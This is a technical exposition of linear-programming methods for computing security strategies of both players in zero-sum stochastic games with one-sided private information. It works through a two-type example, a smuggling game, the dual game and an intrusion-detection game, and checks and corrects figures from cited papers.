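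With two types, a simple search finds all the pieces. It first solves the program at $p=0$ and $p=1$, each time taking the tightest bound on the type with probability zero, and finds the belief at which the two lines cross. It then solves the program at that belief. If the value is as high as the crossing point, there are no other pieces between the two lines. If it is lower, the solution gives a new line, and the search continues on both sides of it. The search must find every piece, because a missing one leaves the upper bound on some continuation variables too high, and the program then overstates what the informed player can guarantee.

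The calculation keeps a separate set of pieces for each public state. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) does the same for a pursuer who cannot see the evader and whose own position both sides know. The linear programs one stage earlier then use the pieces stored for each position as their data.

### Two stages of the two-type example

The last stage of the two-type example has value $\min(p,1-p)$, with payoff bounds $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. There is only one public state, so the continuation variables are $c(U)$ and $c(D)$. The program for the first of two stages is

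$$\begin{aligned}\max\quad & v\\ \text{subject to}\quad & Z(U,A)+c(U)+c(D)\ge v, && Z(D,B)+c(U)+c(D)\ge v,\\ & c(U)\le Z(U,A), && c(U)\le Z(U,B),\\ & c(D)\le Z(D,A), && c(D)\le Z(D,B),\end{aligned}$$

with weights that add up to $p$ for type A and $1-p$ for type B. The first two inequalities belong to columns L and R.

Adding inequalities gives ceilings on $v$. From column L alone,

$$v\le Z(U,A)+c(U)+c(D)\le 2Z(U,A)+Z(D,A)\le 2p.$$

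For another ceiling, take half of each column inequality, replace $c(U)$ by the average of its two limits, and replace $c(D)$ by $Z(D,A)$:

$$v\le Z(U,A)+Z(D,A)+\tfrac12 Z(U,B)+\tfrac12 Z(D,B)=p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12(1+p).$$

Exchanging the types and the actions gives two more, $2(1-p)$ and $1-p/2$. The informed player can reach the lowest of the four at every belief. When $p$ is at most 1/3, it puts all of type A's weight on U and gives $Z(D,B)$ any size from $p$ to $1-2p$, which yields $2p$. When $p$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, it sets $Z(U,A)$, $Z(U,B)$ and $Z(D,B)$ all equal to $(1-p)/2$, which yields $(1+p)/2$. The rest follows by symmetry, so

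$$V_2(p)=\min\Big(2p,\ \frac{1+p}{2},\ 1-\frac p2,\ 2(1-p)\Big).$$

The payoff bounds for types A and B on the four pieces are $(2,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,1)$ and $(0,2)$. Here is the optimal play for three priors:

| Prior in A | A plays U | B plays D | Belief after U | Belief after D | First stage | Last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | always | 1/3 to 2/3 of the time | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
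| 2/5 | 3/4 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 7/10 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In the second row the informed player reveals something about the type without lowering the expected value of the last stage. The beliefs 1/2 and 1/4 both lie on the straight piece of $V_1$ where the value is $p$, so the average value after the split equals the value before it, which is 2/5. If the informed player ignored the type, they would earn only $p(1-p)=0.24$ in the first stage instead of 0.3.

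At even odds, any such move causes a loss. The two possible beliefs average 1/2, so if one rises, the other falls, and they land on different pieces. This is why, in the earlier two-stage table, the last stage lost twice as much as the first stage gained.

Revealing nothing is the only way to reach 3/4. To show this, we add the six inequalities, using multipliers of 1/2 for each column inequality, 1/4 and 3/4 for the first and second limits on $c(U)$, and 3/4 and 1/4 for the first and second limits on $c(D)$. Every joint weight then has the coefficient 3/4, and the weights add up to one, so $v\le 3/4$. Because every multiplier is positive, $v=3/4$ requires all six inequalities to hold with equality. The four weights must then be equal, so each type plays U half the time and the uninformed player learns nothing.

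By symmetry, we can let type A play U and type B play D with the same probability $u$ at the first of three stages. The informed player then earns $u/2$ at that stage and $V_2(u)$ over the other two. The total, $u/2+V_2(u)$, equals 1 for every $u$ from 1/2 to 2/3 and is lower elsewhere. Hence $V_3(1/2)=1$, and the informed player can reveal a little at the first stage without losing anything. The average per stage falls from 1/2 to 3/8 to 1/3 as the game lengthens from one stage to three, and it tends to 1/4 in the long run.

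### Adding a public state

Now suppose that playing U at the first stage doubles all payoffs at the second. The game has two public states, normal and doubled, and U leads to the doubled one. The value of the last stage there is $2\min(p,1-p)$, with payoff bounds $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. In the program, only the limits on $c(U)$ change:

$$c(U)\le 2Z(U,A),\qquad c(U)\le 2Z(U,B).$$

At even odds, column R gives the ceiling

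$$v\le Z(D,B)+c(U)+c(D)\le Z(D,B)+2Z(U,B)+Z(D,B)=2\cdot\tfrac12=1.$$

If the informed player plays U whatever its type, the uninformed player can answer with R and lose nothing at the first stage, but it then faces the doubled last stage with no information about the type and loses $2\cdot\tfrac12=1$. The value is therefore 1, compared with 3/4 without doubling. If the informed player instead played U as type A and D as type B, it would still get only 1/2.

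The informed player is indifferent between the larger stakes and the first-stage income because U multiplies the later payoffs by exactly two. Any mixture that is the same for both types and puts probability at least one half on U also guarantees 1. If U multiplied the later payoffs by more than two, playing U every time would be the only optimal strategy.

The uninformed player can also influence the state. Suppose that it is column L, rather than row U, that doubles the later payoffs. The continuation terms then count twice in the inequality for L and once in the inequality for R:

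$$Z(U,A)+2\big[c(U)+c(D)\big]\ge v,\qquad Z(D,B)+c(U)+c(D)\ge v,$$

with the original limits on $c(U)$ and $c(D)$. At even odds neither $Z(D,B)$ nor $c(U)+c(D)$ can exceed 1/2, so the value is at most 1. The informed player reaches it only by playing D as both types. The uninformed player then either plays R and pays 1/2 on average at each stage, or plays L, pays nothing now and pays 1 later. In both variants the informed player hides its type completely, but the public state determines which action it uses to do so.

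### One program for the whole game

We can put all the stages into one linear program instead of storing pieces. The stage program keeps $c(a,s')$ below the value of a shorter game, and that value is the optimum of a maximising linear program with the row $Z(a,\cdot)$ on its right-hand side. We can therefore replace the shorter game's pieces with its linear program, and repeat this down to the last stage.

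The result has one table of weights $Z_h$ and one number $v_h$ for every history $h$ of public states and of the informed player's own actions. If $s$ is the current state in $h$, the constraints are

$$\sum_{k,a}M_s^k(a,b)\,Z_h(a,k)+\sum_{a,s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v_{(h,a,s')}\ge v_h\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_{a'}Z_{(h,a,s')}(a',k)=Z_h(a,k).$$

The weights of type $k$ add up to $p^k$ at the start, the numbers $v_h$ are zero after the last stage, and the objective is $v$ at the starting state. Each weight is the prior probability of the type times the probabilities of the informed player's actions along the history. It leaves out the transition probabilities, which already appear in the inequalities as $q$.

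When the uninformed player cannot influence the state, the continuation terms are the same for every $b$, and they can move into the objective. With a single public state the program then takes a simpler form:

$$\max\sum_h \ell_h\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k,a}M^k(a,b)\,Z_h(a,k)\ge\ell_h\ \text{ for every } h \text{ and } b,$$

together with the same equalities. Here $\ell_h$ is the part of the total that the informed player guarantees at the stage after $h$. In the two-stage example at even odds, the program has three such numbers, one for the first stage and one each for the last stage after U and after D. Each is 1/4, and together they make 3/4.

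This form goes back to Li and Shamma (2014), in *LP formulation of asymmetric zero-sum stochastic games*. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* gives it for a hidden state that changes from stage to stage, with odds that depend on the informed player's action. If $Q_a(j,k)$ is the probability that the hidden state moves from $j$ to $k$ after action $a$, the equality becomes

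$$\sum_{a'}Z_{(h,a)}(a',k)=\sum_j Z_h(a,j)\,Q_a(j,k).$$

The program multiplies the weights by the transition matrix $Q_a$ before carrying them to the next stage. This step is also linear, so a hidden state that changes between stages adds no difficulty to the informed player's program. If the type is fixed, $Q_a$ is the identity matrix.

The single program needs only one solver run and no search for pieces, but its solution covers only one prior and one starting state. It leaves out the uninformed player's past actions, so the two-type example has $2^{t-1}$ histories at stage $t$ instead of $4^{t-1}$, or 512 instead of 262,144 at stage ten, though the number still doubles with every stage. The stage-by-stage method requires more computation at the start but gives a solution for every belief. It is the better choice if the prior may change, or if the informed player may have to continue after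 an action that its strategy did not include.

### Reading off the strategy and the belief

In either version, as at the last stage, we divide each column of the table by its sum to get each type's strategy, and each row by its sum to get the beliefs. We now do this division after the solver has finished, when the weights are known numbers.

In the two-stage example with a prior of 2/5 for type A, the optimal weights are 0.3 on U and 0.1 on D for type A, and 0.3 on each action for type B. If chance draws type A, the informed player therefore plays U with probability 3/4. After U, the row is $(0.3,0.3)$, so the belief in type A moves to 1/2, and at the last stage type A plays U and type B plays D. After D, the row is $(0.1,0.3)$, so the belief moves to 1/4. At the last stage type A still plays U, but type B need only play D with probability 1/3 or more.

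The informed player needs the whole table for this, including the column for the type it does not have, but need not remember how the belief arose. *Security Strategies of Both Players* describes a procedure that solves the program at the current belief, plays one stage, updates the belief and solves again for the remaining stages. With this procedure, we can skip the normalisation and put the row itself on the right-hand side of the next program, which scales the optimal weights and the value but leaves the strategy unchanged.

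If no type plays an action, its row is all zeros, and we can't compute a belief or a later strategy from it. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the informed player never takes that action. But a perfect Bayesian equilibrium must also define play after that action, so we have to choose a belief there and solve the rest of the game from it.

Some methods choose the beliefs first and derive the action probabilities from them. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) divides continuous-time games into short steps and applies backward induction. At each step the informed player selects a few beliefs $p_i$ and the probabilities $\lambda_i$ of reaching them, with one action for each belief. Each type then draws its action with the probabilities given by the splitting lemma. The product $\lambda_ip_i^k$ is the joint weight of action $i$ and type $k$, so the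 two descriptions contain the same information.

For games of this kind, *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) reports that the informed player never needs to randomise over more actions than there are types. This bound would make the stage program considerably smaller, but it does not hold when the players choose simultaneously from a payoff table. If it did, the informed player would never need to mix when there is only one type, yet the row player in the table with 3 and 1 on the diagonal must mix to guarantee 3/4.

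### Earlier algorithms and a smuggling game

Linear programming algorithms for such games predate the single program. In *Markov games with incomplete information*, Krausz and Rieder (1997) consider zero-sum games in which the second player never learns the current state of an underlying Markov chain. They prove that the game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies. They also present algorithms, based on results from linear programming, that compute an optimal strategy for each player in finitely many steps. Exact calculation is possible over a fixed number of stages because the value remains piecewise linear when the hidden state changes, so a finite list of numbers describes it at every belief.

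In *A Smuggling Game with the Secrecy of Smuggler's Information*, Hohzaki (2012) applies stage-by-stage linear programs to a game between Customs and a smuggler. Over $N$ days, Customs can patrol $K$ times and the smuggler can ship contraband $L$ times. A shipment on a day without a patrol always succeeds and earns the smuggler 1. If a patrol meets a shipment, Customs may capture the smuggler and end the game, the shipment may get through, or neither may happen. The smuggler sees every patrol, but Customs does not see past shipments. The public state is therefore the number of days and patrols left, and the smuggler's type is the number of shipments left, which changes during play.

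Hohzaki guesses a belief and treats the continuation values there as constants. The algorithm restricts beliefs to a grid, tries pairs of beliefs for the next day, solves the stage program for each pair, and keeps a pair if the solution reproduces it. A second pass then repeats the calculation with exact beliefs. In four of the 76 games in Hohzaki's tables, this second pass alternates between two nearby values without converging. One of these games has four days, one patrol and two shipments. When a patrol meets a shipment, it captures the smuggler with probability 0.5, in which case the smuggler loses 2, and lets the shipment through with probability 0.3. The two values for the smuggler's expected gain in this game are 1.19 and 1.17.

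Using joint weights avoids the guessing here too. Suppose Customs patrols and captures nobody, and let $p_1$ be the probability of capture when a patrol meets a shipment. The weight on having $l$ shipments left is then $(1-p_1)$ times the weight on having had $l+1$ and shipping, plus the weight on having had $l$ and waiting. This update is linear in the joint weights, so the stage program applies with small changes.

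Let $y$ be the probability that the smuggler ships on the first day. If Customs patrols that day, it has no patrols left, and the smuggler's expected total is $2-2.2y$. If Customs waits, the smuggler gets $y$ now plus the value of the last three days. Working back from the final day, that value is the smaller of $0.541y+0.946(1-y)$ and $0.625y+0.938(1-y)$. The smuggler does best with $y\approx0.377$, where the first expression is smaller and the expected total is 1.170. Using the second expression would give 1.190, which the smuggler cannot guarantee.

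In the five-day version of the same game, where Hohzaki's candidates are 1.35 and 1.32, the exact value is 1.316. If Customs could see past shipments in the four-day game, the smuggler would gain 1.15, so secrecy adds about 0.02 to the smuggler's gain. Hohzaki's higher candidate for the four-day game would suggest twice that.

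## Working backwards for the uninformed player

In the two-stage example at even odds, the uninformed player can hold the total to 3/4, but copying the informed player's method may not find a strategy that does so. A common mistake is to work out the belief after each action from the informed player's optimal strategy, solve the remaining game at that belief, and play any optimal mixture that the solver returns. The total can then exceed the value of the game.

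### Why solving at the current belief fails

The informed player's optimal strategy reveals nothing at the first stage, so the belief is 1/2 at both stages. If we solve each stage separately, the uninformed player can mix L and R evenly at both. At the last stage, every mixture is optimal at this belief. At the first stage, an even mixture holds the total to 3/4 if we count the last stage at its value, because the earlier proof that the informed player cannot guarantee more than 3/4 gave columns L and R equal weight.

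If the uninformed player mixes evenly at both stages, type A can play U twice and expect 1/2 each time, and type B can do the same with D. Each type then expects a total of 1, so the uninformed player concedes 1 instead of 3/4.

The first-stage calculation was correct, but it used the true belief to value the last stage. If type A always plays U and type B always plays D, the first action reveals the type. An opponent who knew this strategy would answer U with R and D with L, and would lose nothing in the last stage. The uninformed player does not know the strategy, so it computes its belief from the one it expects, gets 1/2, and mixes evenly again.

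Changing the mixture at the last stage does not help if the new mixture is the same after U and after D. Suppose the uninformed player chooses L with probability $y_1$ at the first stage and $y_2$ at the second. Type A earns $y_1+y_2$ by always playing U, and type B earns $2-y_1-y_2$ by always playing D. The average is 1 for every $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the uninformed player has to react to the first action. A strategy that depends only on the belief cannot do this, because the first action does not change the belief.

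The recursion on beliefs has the same limitation in general. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014) point out in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* that it yields optimal strategies only for the informed player, since that player controls the belief. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about continuous-time games in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*.

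After any action that the informed player's optimal strategy uses, a security strategy of the uninformed player must still continue in a way that is optimal at the new belief. But when several continuations are optimal there, the uninformed player cannot tell from the belief which of them fits the earlier stages.

### Carrying payoff bounds from stage to stage

Instead of a belief, the uninformed player can keep track of how much each type may still gain. Take a game with one public state, and suppose that the uninformed player begins a stage with a payoff bound $w^k$ for each type. It chooses a mixture $y$ and, for every action $a$ that it might see, a new list of bounds $u^k(a)$ for the remaining stages, such that

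$$\sum_b M^k(a,b)\,y(b)+u^k(a)\le w^k\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } k.$$

If the uninformed player can enforce the new bounds from the next stage on, type $k$ cannot expect more than $w^k$ in total, whichever action it plays now. This argument does not use the belief or the informed player's strategy.

The uninformed player needs a strategy for the shorter game that holds every type to its new bound. The calculation for the informed player has already stored the lists $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that describe the linear pieces of $V_{n-1}$, each with a strategy that enforces it. The uninformed player can also enforce any average of these lists, by drawing one at random and following its strategy, and can raise any of the bounds in an enforceable list. No other list is enforceable, because an enforceable list $u$ must satisfy $\sum_kp^ku^k\ge V_{n-1}(p)$ at every belief $p$, and only these lists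 do.

We can therefore write the new bounds as $u^k(a)=\sum_i\lambda_i(a)\,w_i^k$, where $\lambda_i(a)$ is the probability of continuing with list $i$ after seeing $a$. At the first stage the uninformed player solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{y,\lambda,w}\quad&\sum_kp^kw^k\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y(b)+\sum_i\lambda_i(a)\,w_i^k\le w^k&&\text{for every } a \text{ and } k,\\ &\sum_i\lambda_i(a)=1\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_by(b)=1,\qquad y,\lambda\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

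The prior appears only in the objective, where it selects the starting bounds. From then on, the uninformed player plays $y$, sees the action $a$, and takes $u(a)$ as its current bounds. At each later stage, the $w^k$ on the right-hand side are given, and the program only has to find a mixture and new bounds that satisfy the constraints. Rounding can make the given bounds slightly too tight, so it is safer to replace $w^k$ with $w^k+e$ and minimise the common excess $e$.

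If the type is fixed and there is a single public state, the new bounds follow by subtraction. Raising a bound until its constraint holds with equality does no harm, so we can set

$$u^k(a)=w^k-\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y(b).$$

The uninformed player deducts type $k$'s expected payoff from action $a$ against the mixture, rather than the payoff type $k$ would have received against the column actually played. Deducting the latter can leave a bound that the uninformed player cannot enforce. In the two-type example, the first-stage bound for type A at even odds will turn out to be 3/4. If the outcome is (U,L), deducting the 1 that type A would have received leaves a bound of $-1/4$, but the uninformed player cannot hold type A below zero.

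### The two-type example from the other side

At the last stage of the two-type example, L with probability $t$ holds type A to $t$ and type B to $1-t$. The enforceable lists are therefore those with non-negative entries that add up to at least 1. Let $y$ be the probability of L at the first of two stages. The four constraints are

$$\begin{aligned} y+u^A(U)&\le w^A, & u^A(D)&\le w^A,\\ u^B(U)&\le w^B, & (1-y)+u^B(D)&\le w^B.\end{aligned}$$

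Adding them gives $2(w^A+w^B)\ge 1+1+1=3$, where one unit comes from the first stage and one from each pair of new bounds. At even odds the cost $(w^A+w^B)/2$ is thus at least 3/4. The following strategy attains it:

| Public history | Belief in A | Bounds for A and B | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After U | 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 |
| After D | 1/2 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 |

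Type A could expect 1/2 from U at the first stage, so its bound falls from 3/4 to 1/4 after U. The uninformed player then chooses L with probability 1/4, which limits type A to 1/4 and type B to 3/4. If type A opens with D, it gives up the 1/2 from the first stage but can expect 3/4 at the last stage. Both openings are therefore worth 3/4 to type A, and the same is true for type B.

The belief is 1/2 in all three rows. At the last stage, this belief allows any mixture, but the bounds narrow the choice to one. After U, they require $t\le1/4$ and $1-t\le3/4$, so $t=1/4$.

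Other optimal strategies exist at even odds, since $w^A$ can take any value from 1/2 to 1 as long as the two bounds add up to 3/2. All of them choose L half the time at the first stage, and L is always more likely after D than after U by exactly 1/2. For other priors, the starting bounds are the coefficients of the linear pieces of $V_2$ found earlier:

| Prior in A | Starting bounds for A and B | L at first | L after U | L after D | Total conceded |
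|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 and 0 | always | always | always | 1/2 |
| 2/5 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | always | 7/10 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

In the middle row, the belief after U is again 1/2, but the uninformed player must mix evenly there. The player must therefore play L with probability 1/2 after one prior and 1/4 after another, even though the belief and the one-stage game are the same.

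Solving the informed player's program also gives this strategy. At even odds, the strategy's last-stage probabilities are the multipliers from the earlier proof that revealing nothing is the only way to reach 3/4. Those multipliers apply to two limits for $c(U)$ and two for $c(D)$. In each pair, the first limit comes from L's list, $(1,0)$, and the second from R's list, $(0,1)$.

### When the uninformed player's action moves the public state

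With several public states, the new bounds also depend on the next state $s'$. If the odds of reaching $s'$ depend on the uninformed player's action, the constraint for type $k$ and action $a$ becomes

$$\sum_by(b)\Big[M^k_s(a,b)+\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,u^k(a,b,s')\Big]\le w^k.$$

This multiplies the unknown $y(b)$ by the unknown bounds $u^k(a,b,s')$, which would make the program bilinear. The joint weights removed a product of this kind for the informed player, and the same device works here. Introduce the continuation variable $C^k(a,b,s')=y(b)\,u^k(a,b,s')$, the new bound scaled by the probability of the action. The program is then

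$$\begin{aligned}\min_{y,C,\Lambda,w}\quad&\sum_kp^kw^k\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_bM^k_s(a,b)\,y(b)+\sum_{b,s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,C^k(a,b,s')\le w^k&&\text{for every } a,k,\\ &C^k(a,b,s')=\sum_i\Lambda_i(a,b,s')\,w_i^k(s')&&\text{for every } a,b,s',k,\\ &\sum_i\Lambda_i(a,b,s')=y(b)&&\text{for every } a,b,s',\\ &\sum_by(b)=1,\qquad y,\Lambda\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Lambda_i(a,b,s')$ is the probability of playing $b$ and then, if the informed player has played $a$ and the state is $s'$, continuing with list $i$. Its sum over $i$ is $y(b)$ instead of one, which keeps every constraint linear. Dividing the value of $C^k(a,b,s')$ in the solution by $y(b)$ gives the new bounds. This division is undefined when $y(b)=0$, but in that case the uninformed player never plays $b$.

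Other programs for games with private information use the same substitution. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) replaces the product of a player's mixture and its choice for the next stage with one joint distribution, which gives a linear program. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), the less informed player's stage program has a value for each hidden state, a probability for each action, and, for each action and next state, weights on the stored pieces of the value. These correspond to $w^k$, $y(b)$ and $\Lambda_i$, although the less informed player maximises in that paper.

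For an example, return to the variant of the two-stage game in which column L doubles the payoffs of the last stage. The new bounds must add up to at least 2 in the doubled state and at least 1 in the normal one, so their scaled versions must add up to at least $2y$ and $1-y$. Adding the constraints of both types for row U, and then for row D, gives

$$w^A+w^B\ge y+2y+(1-y)=1+2y,\qquad w^A+w^B\ge(1-y)+2y+(1-y)=2.$$

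At even odds, the cost is therefore at least 1, which matches what the informed player can guarantee. The uninformed player can attain this cost with any $y$ up to 1/2. With $y=1/2$, one solution has scaled bounds of 1/3 for type A and 2/3 for type B in the doubled state after U. Dividing by $y$ gives bounds of 2/3 and 4/3, which the uninformed player enforces by choosing L with probability 1/3. Setting $y=0$ gives a simpler strategy with the same cost, in which the uninformed player plays R first and then L if the informed player played D.

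The program can be made smaller because the new bounds need not depend on $b$. If several of the uninformed player's actions could have led to $s'$, the player can replace the lists of bounds for those actions with their average, weighted by the probability that each action led there. An average of enforceable lists is enforceable, and averaging leaves the constraints unchanged. This leaves one set of weights $\Lambda_i(a,s')$, which sum to the probability $\sum_by(b)\,q(s'\mid s,a,b)$ of reaching $s'$ after $a$. The smaller program is the dual of the informed player's stage program, and its $\Lambda_i(a,s')$ are the multipliers on the limits for $c(a,s')$. By strong duality its optimum is $V_n(s,p)$, so the uninformed player concedes exactly this value.

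The uninformed player can also solve for all the stages at once. With a fixed type and one public state, let $y_h$ be its mixture after the informed player's past actions $h$. The program is

$$\min_{y,w}\sum_kp^kw^k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^N\sum_bM^k(a_t,b)\,y_{(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}(b)\le w^k\quad\text{for every } k \text{ and every } a_1,\dots,a_N,$$

where each $y_h$ is a probability distribution. There is one best-response constraint for each type and each complete sequence of actions. In the two-type example with ten stages, this makes 1,023 mixtures and 2,048 constraints. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* gives a version for a hidden state that changes during play, with constraints for every sequence of hidden states as well. It uses this large program once, to find the starting bounds, and then solves a new program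 at each stage from the current bounds.

### The dual game

The smallest common excess $e$ in the stage program is also the value of another game, called the dual game. According to Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton, Bernard De Meyer introduced it in 1996 to provide a recursion that the uninformed player could use. In the dual game, the informed player secretly chooses the type and pays a fee $w^k$ for choosing type $k$, so the fees replace the prior from which chance drew the type in the original game. Play then continues as before.

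Write $D_n(w)$ for the value of the dual game with $n$ stages and fees $w$, leaving out the public state. Two formulas link it to the original game:

$$D_n(w)=\max_p\Big[V_n(p)-\sum_kp^kw^k\Big],\qquad V_n(p)=\min_w\Big[D_n(w)+\sum_kp^kw^k\Big].$$

The first holds because the informed player can choose the type at random with any probabilities $p$, then play the original game with $p$ as the prior and pay the average fee.

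For the second, let the uninformed player use an optimal strategy of the dual game with fees $w$. No type can earn more than $D_n(w)$ after its fee, so type $k$ earns at most $D_n(w)+w^k$ before it. The original game has no fees, so the same strategy concedes at most $D_n(w)+\sum_kp^kw^k$ there, and $V_n(p)$ never exceeds the expression in brackets. The two are equal if the fees are the payoff bounds of a security strategy at $p$. The dual game is then worth zero, because no type can earn more than its fee.

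The argument also shows that if $w$ attains the minimum in the second formula, any optimal strategy for the uninformed player in the dual game is a security strategy in the original game. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton note that a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the dual game is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the original. Ghimire and colleagues attribute to De Meyer the converse result that every security strategy in the original game is optimal in the dual game whose fees are the types' best-reply payoffs, so searching the dual game excludes no security strategies.

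If the fee in the two-stage example is 1 for type A and 0 for type B, the first formula has the informed player maximise $V_2(p)-p$, so it chooses type A with probability $p=1/3$. Its expected payoff is 2/3 before the average fee of 1/3, and 1/3 after it. The uninformed player's optimal strategy limits the payoff before the fee to at most 4/3 for type A and 1/3 for type B. It is also optimal in the original game if the prior is 1/3.

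Adding the same amount to every fee lowers $D_n$ by that amount and leaves the strategies unchanged. The minimum in the second formula therefore determines only the differences between the fees, and the payoff bounds are $w^k+D_n(w)$. In the two-stage example at even odds, fees of zero are as good as fees of 3/4, because $D_2(0,0)=3/4$.

According to Li and colleagues, Rosenberg showed in 1998 that a player can base its strategy in the dual game on three things, even if both players have private types: the stage, the belief about its own type, and a list of numbers with one entry for each type of the opponent. The meaning of the list was unclear at first, but Li and colleagues identify each entry as a type's regret, which is the expected payoff to that type so far minus the total that the security strategy allows it. In the example, type A's regret after U is $1/2-3/4=-1/4$, the negative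 of what remains of its bound. A player with only one type needs just the stage and the list, because it has no belief about its own type to track.

If both players have private types, neither can use the recursion on beliefs, because the belief after a stage depends on both players' strategies. De Meyer and Marino extended the dual game to types drawn independently. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton covered types drawn jointly and found that the recursion then needs a weight in addition to the fees.

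Ghimire and colleagues apply the dual game to a simulated American football play with eleven players a side. The offence knows whether it will run or throw, and the defence knows only the probability of each. The play is divided into ten short time steps. At each step the defence splits its current list of bounds into several lists that average to the current one, picks one at random, plays the action assigned to it, and subtracts the step's payoff. It needs at most one more list than there are types. With two types, the defence's game tree has at most $3^{10}=59{,}049$ paths, compared with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for the offence. The computation took 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the offence hid its plan for the first half second.

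That limit on the number of actions assumes that who moves first does not matter when the type is known. Like the informed player's limit, it therefore does not carry over to simultaneous choices from a payoff table. The uninformed player's larger tree may also explain why faster methods have started with the informed player. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* solves about ten subgames a second in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but computes only the informed player's strategy.

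### An intrusion-detection game

*Security Strategies of Both Players* tests programs for both sides on a security game adapted from a textbook by Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar. An administrator chooses between high-level and low-level maintenance of a computer system while an attacker decides whether to attack. The system is either vulnerable or not. The administrator sees its condition, and the attacker sees only the past maintenance. These are the payments from the attacker to the administrator:

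| | Not vulnerable, attack | Not vulnerable, no attack | Vulnerable, attack | Vulnerable, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 3 | −10 | 3 | −11 |
| Low-level | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The hidden condition changes between stages, with the following probabilities that the system is not vulnerable at the next stage:

| | Now not vulnerable | Now vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| High-level | 0.9 | 0.8 |
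| Low-level | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The paper prints the same numbers as the table here but swaps the labels for maintenance and condition. Its computed beliefs show that the labels here are correct. At the first stage, only a vulnerable system receives high-level maintenance, and the paper reports a belief of 0.8 afterwards that the system is not vulnerable. The labels here also give 0.8, whereas the paper's would give 0.1.

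Since the hidden condition can change, the attacker has to average the new bounds over the next condition $j$. The constraint for condition $k$ and maintenance $a$ is

$$\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y(b)+\sum_jQ_a(k,j)\,u^j(a)\le w^k.$$

The paper uses three stages and even odds at the start, and the calculation is short enough to check by hand. Let $y$ be the probability of an attack at the last stage. The administrator of a vulnerable system expects $14y-11$ from high-level maintenance and $-2y$ from low-level maintenance. These are equal at $y=11/16=0.6875$, where both give $-1.375$. If the system is not vulnerable, low-level maintenance is better and gives $-0.6875$. Putting these bounds into the constraints for the stage before, and repeating the step once more, gives

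| Stages to go | Probability of attack | Bound, not vulnerable | Bound, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | −0.6875 | −1.3750 |
| 2 | 0.6617 | −1.9680 | −2.5609 |
| 3 | 0.6653 | −3.1669 | −3.7729 |

The initial regrets in the paper are 3.1669 and 3.7729, the negatives of the bounds in the last row. Their average under the even prior is 3.4699, which matches the reported value of −3.4698 up to sign and rounding. The administrator's and the attacker's programs both give that value. For the first stage, the paper gives an attack probability of 0.6657 and a no-attack probability of 0.3347. These add up to more than one, and the attack probability should be 0.6653.

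The regrets reported for later stages differ from the bounds in the table by a constant, as the dual game allows. With two stages to go, the regrets are 0.9109 and 1.5038 after high-level maintenance, and 0.7568 and 1.3498 after low-level maintenance. The two regrets in each pair differ by about 0.593, as do the two bounds.

The administrator always chooses low-level maintenance for a system that is not vulnerable. For a vulnerable one, it chooses high-level maintenance with probability 0.1875 at the first stage, which makes the attacker's expected payoff at that stage the same for both actions. The row labels for the two conditions are swapped in the second half of the paper's strategy table, so the vulnerable system appears never to receive high-level maintenance.

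This game is easier for the uninformed player than the two-type example. The attack probability depends only on the stage, not on past maintenance. The value follows a single straight line as long as the belief that the system is not vulnerable is below 14/15, and in optimal play that belief never exceeds 0.8. Only one mixture is optimal at each belief reached in optimal play, so an attacker who solved each stage at the current belief would find the same strategy.

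The paper also simulates 1,000 plays between the two computed strategies. The average total is −3.4204, which differs from the value by about 0.05, within the typical sampling error of about 0.1. The paper takes this as a demonstration that both are security strategies, but playing them only against each other cannot show that. In the two-type example, an uninformed player who mistakenly mixes evenly at both stages also loses 3/4 on average against the informed player's optimal strategy, and loses more only if the informed player changes strategy to exploit the mistake. The stronger evidence in the paper is that the two programs give the same value, since one computes what the administrator can guarantee and the other what the attacker can.

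## Checking that the computed strategies form an equilibrium

Each player's strategy comes from a separate linear program, and the two programs have the same optimal value. In a finite zero-sum game, this makes the two strategies a Nash equilibrium, whichever optimal solutions the solver returns.

### The proof

The two optima agree because the programs are duals at every stage. The derivation for the last stage showed this directly. Suppose it also holds for games with $n-1$ stages, so that the lists $w_i(s')$ describe the value of the shorter game and the uninformed player can enforce each of them. Both programs for $n$ stages use these lists as data and have feasible solutions, so by strong duality they have the same optimum, $V_n(s,p)$. The multipliers then give new lists with the same two properties, so the same argument applies to games with $n+1$ stages.

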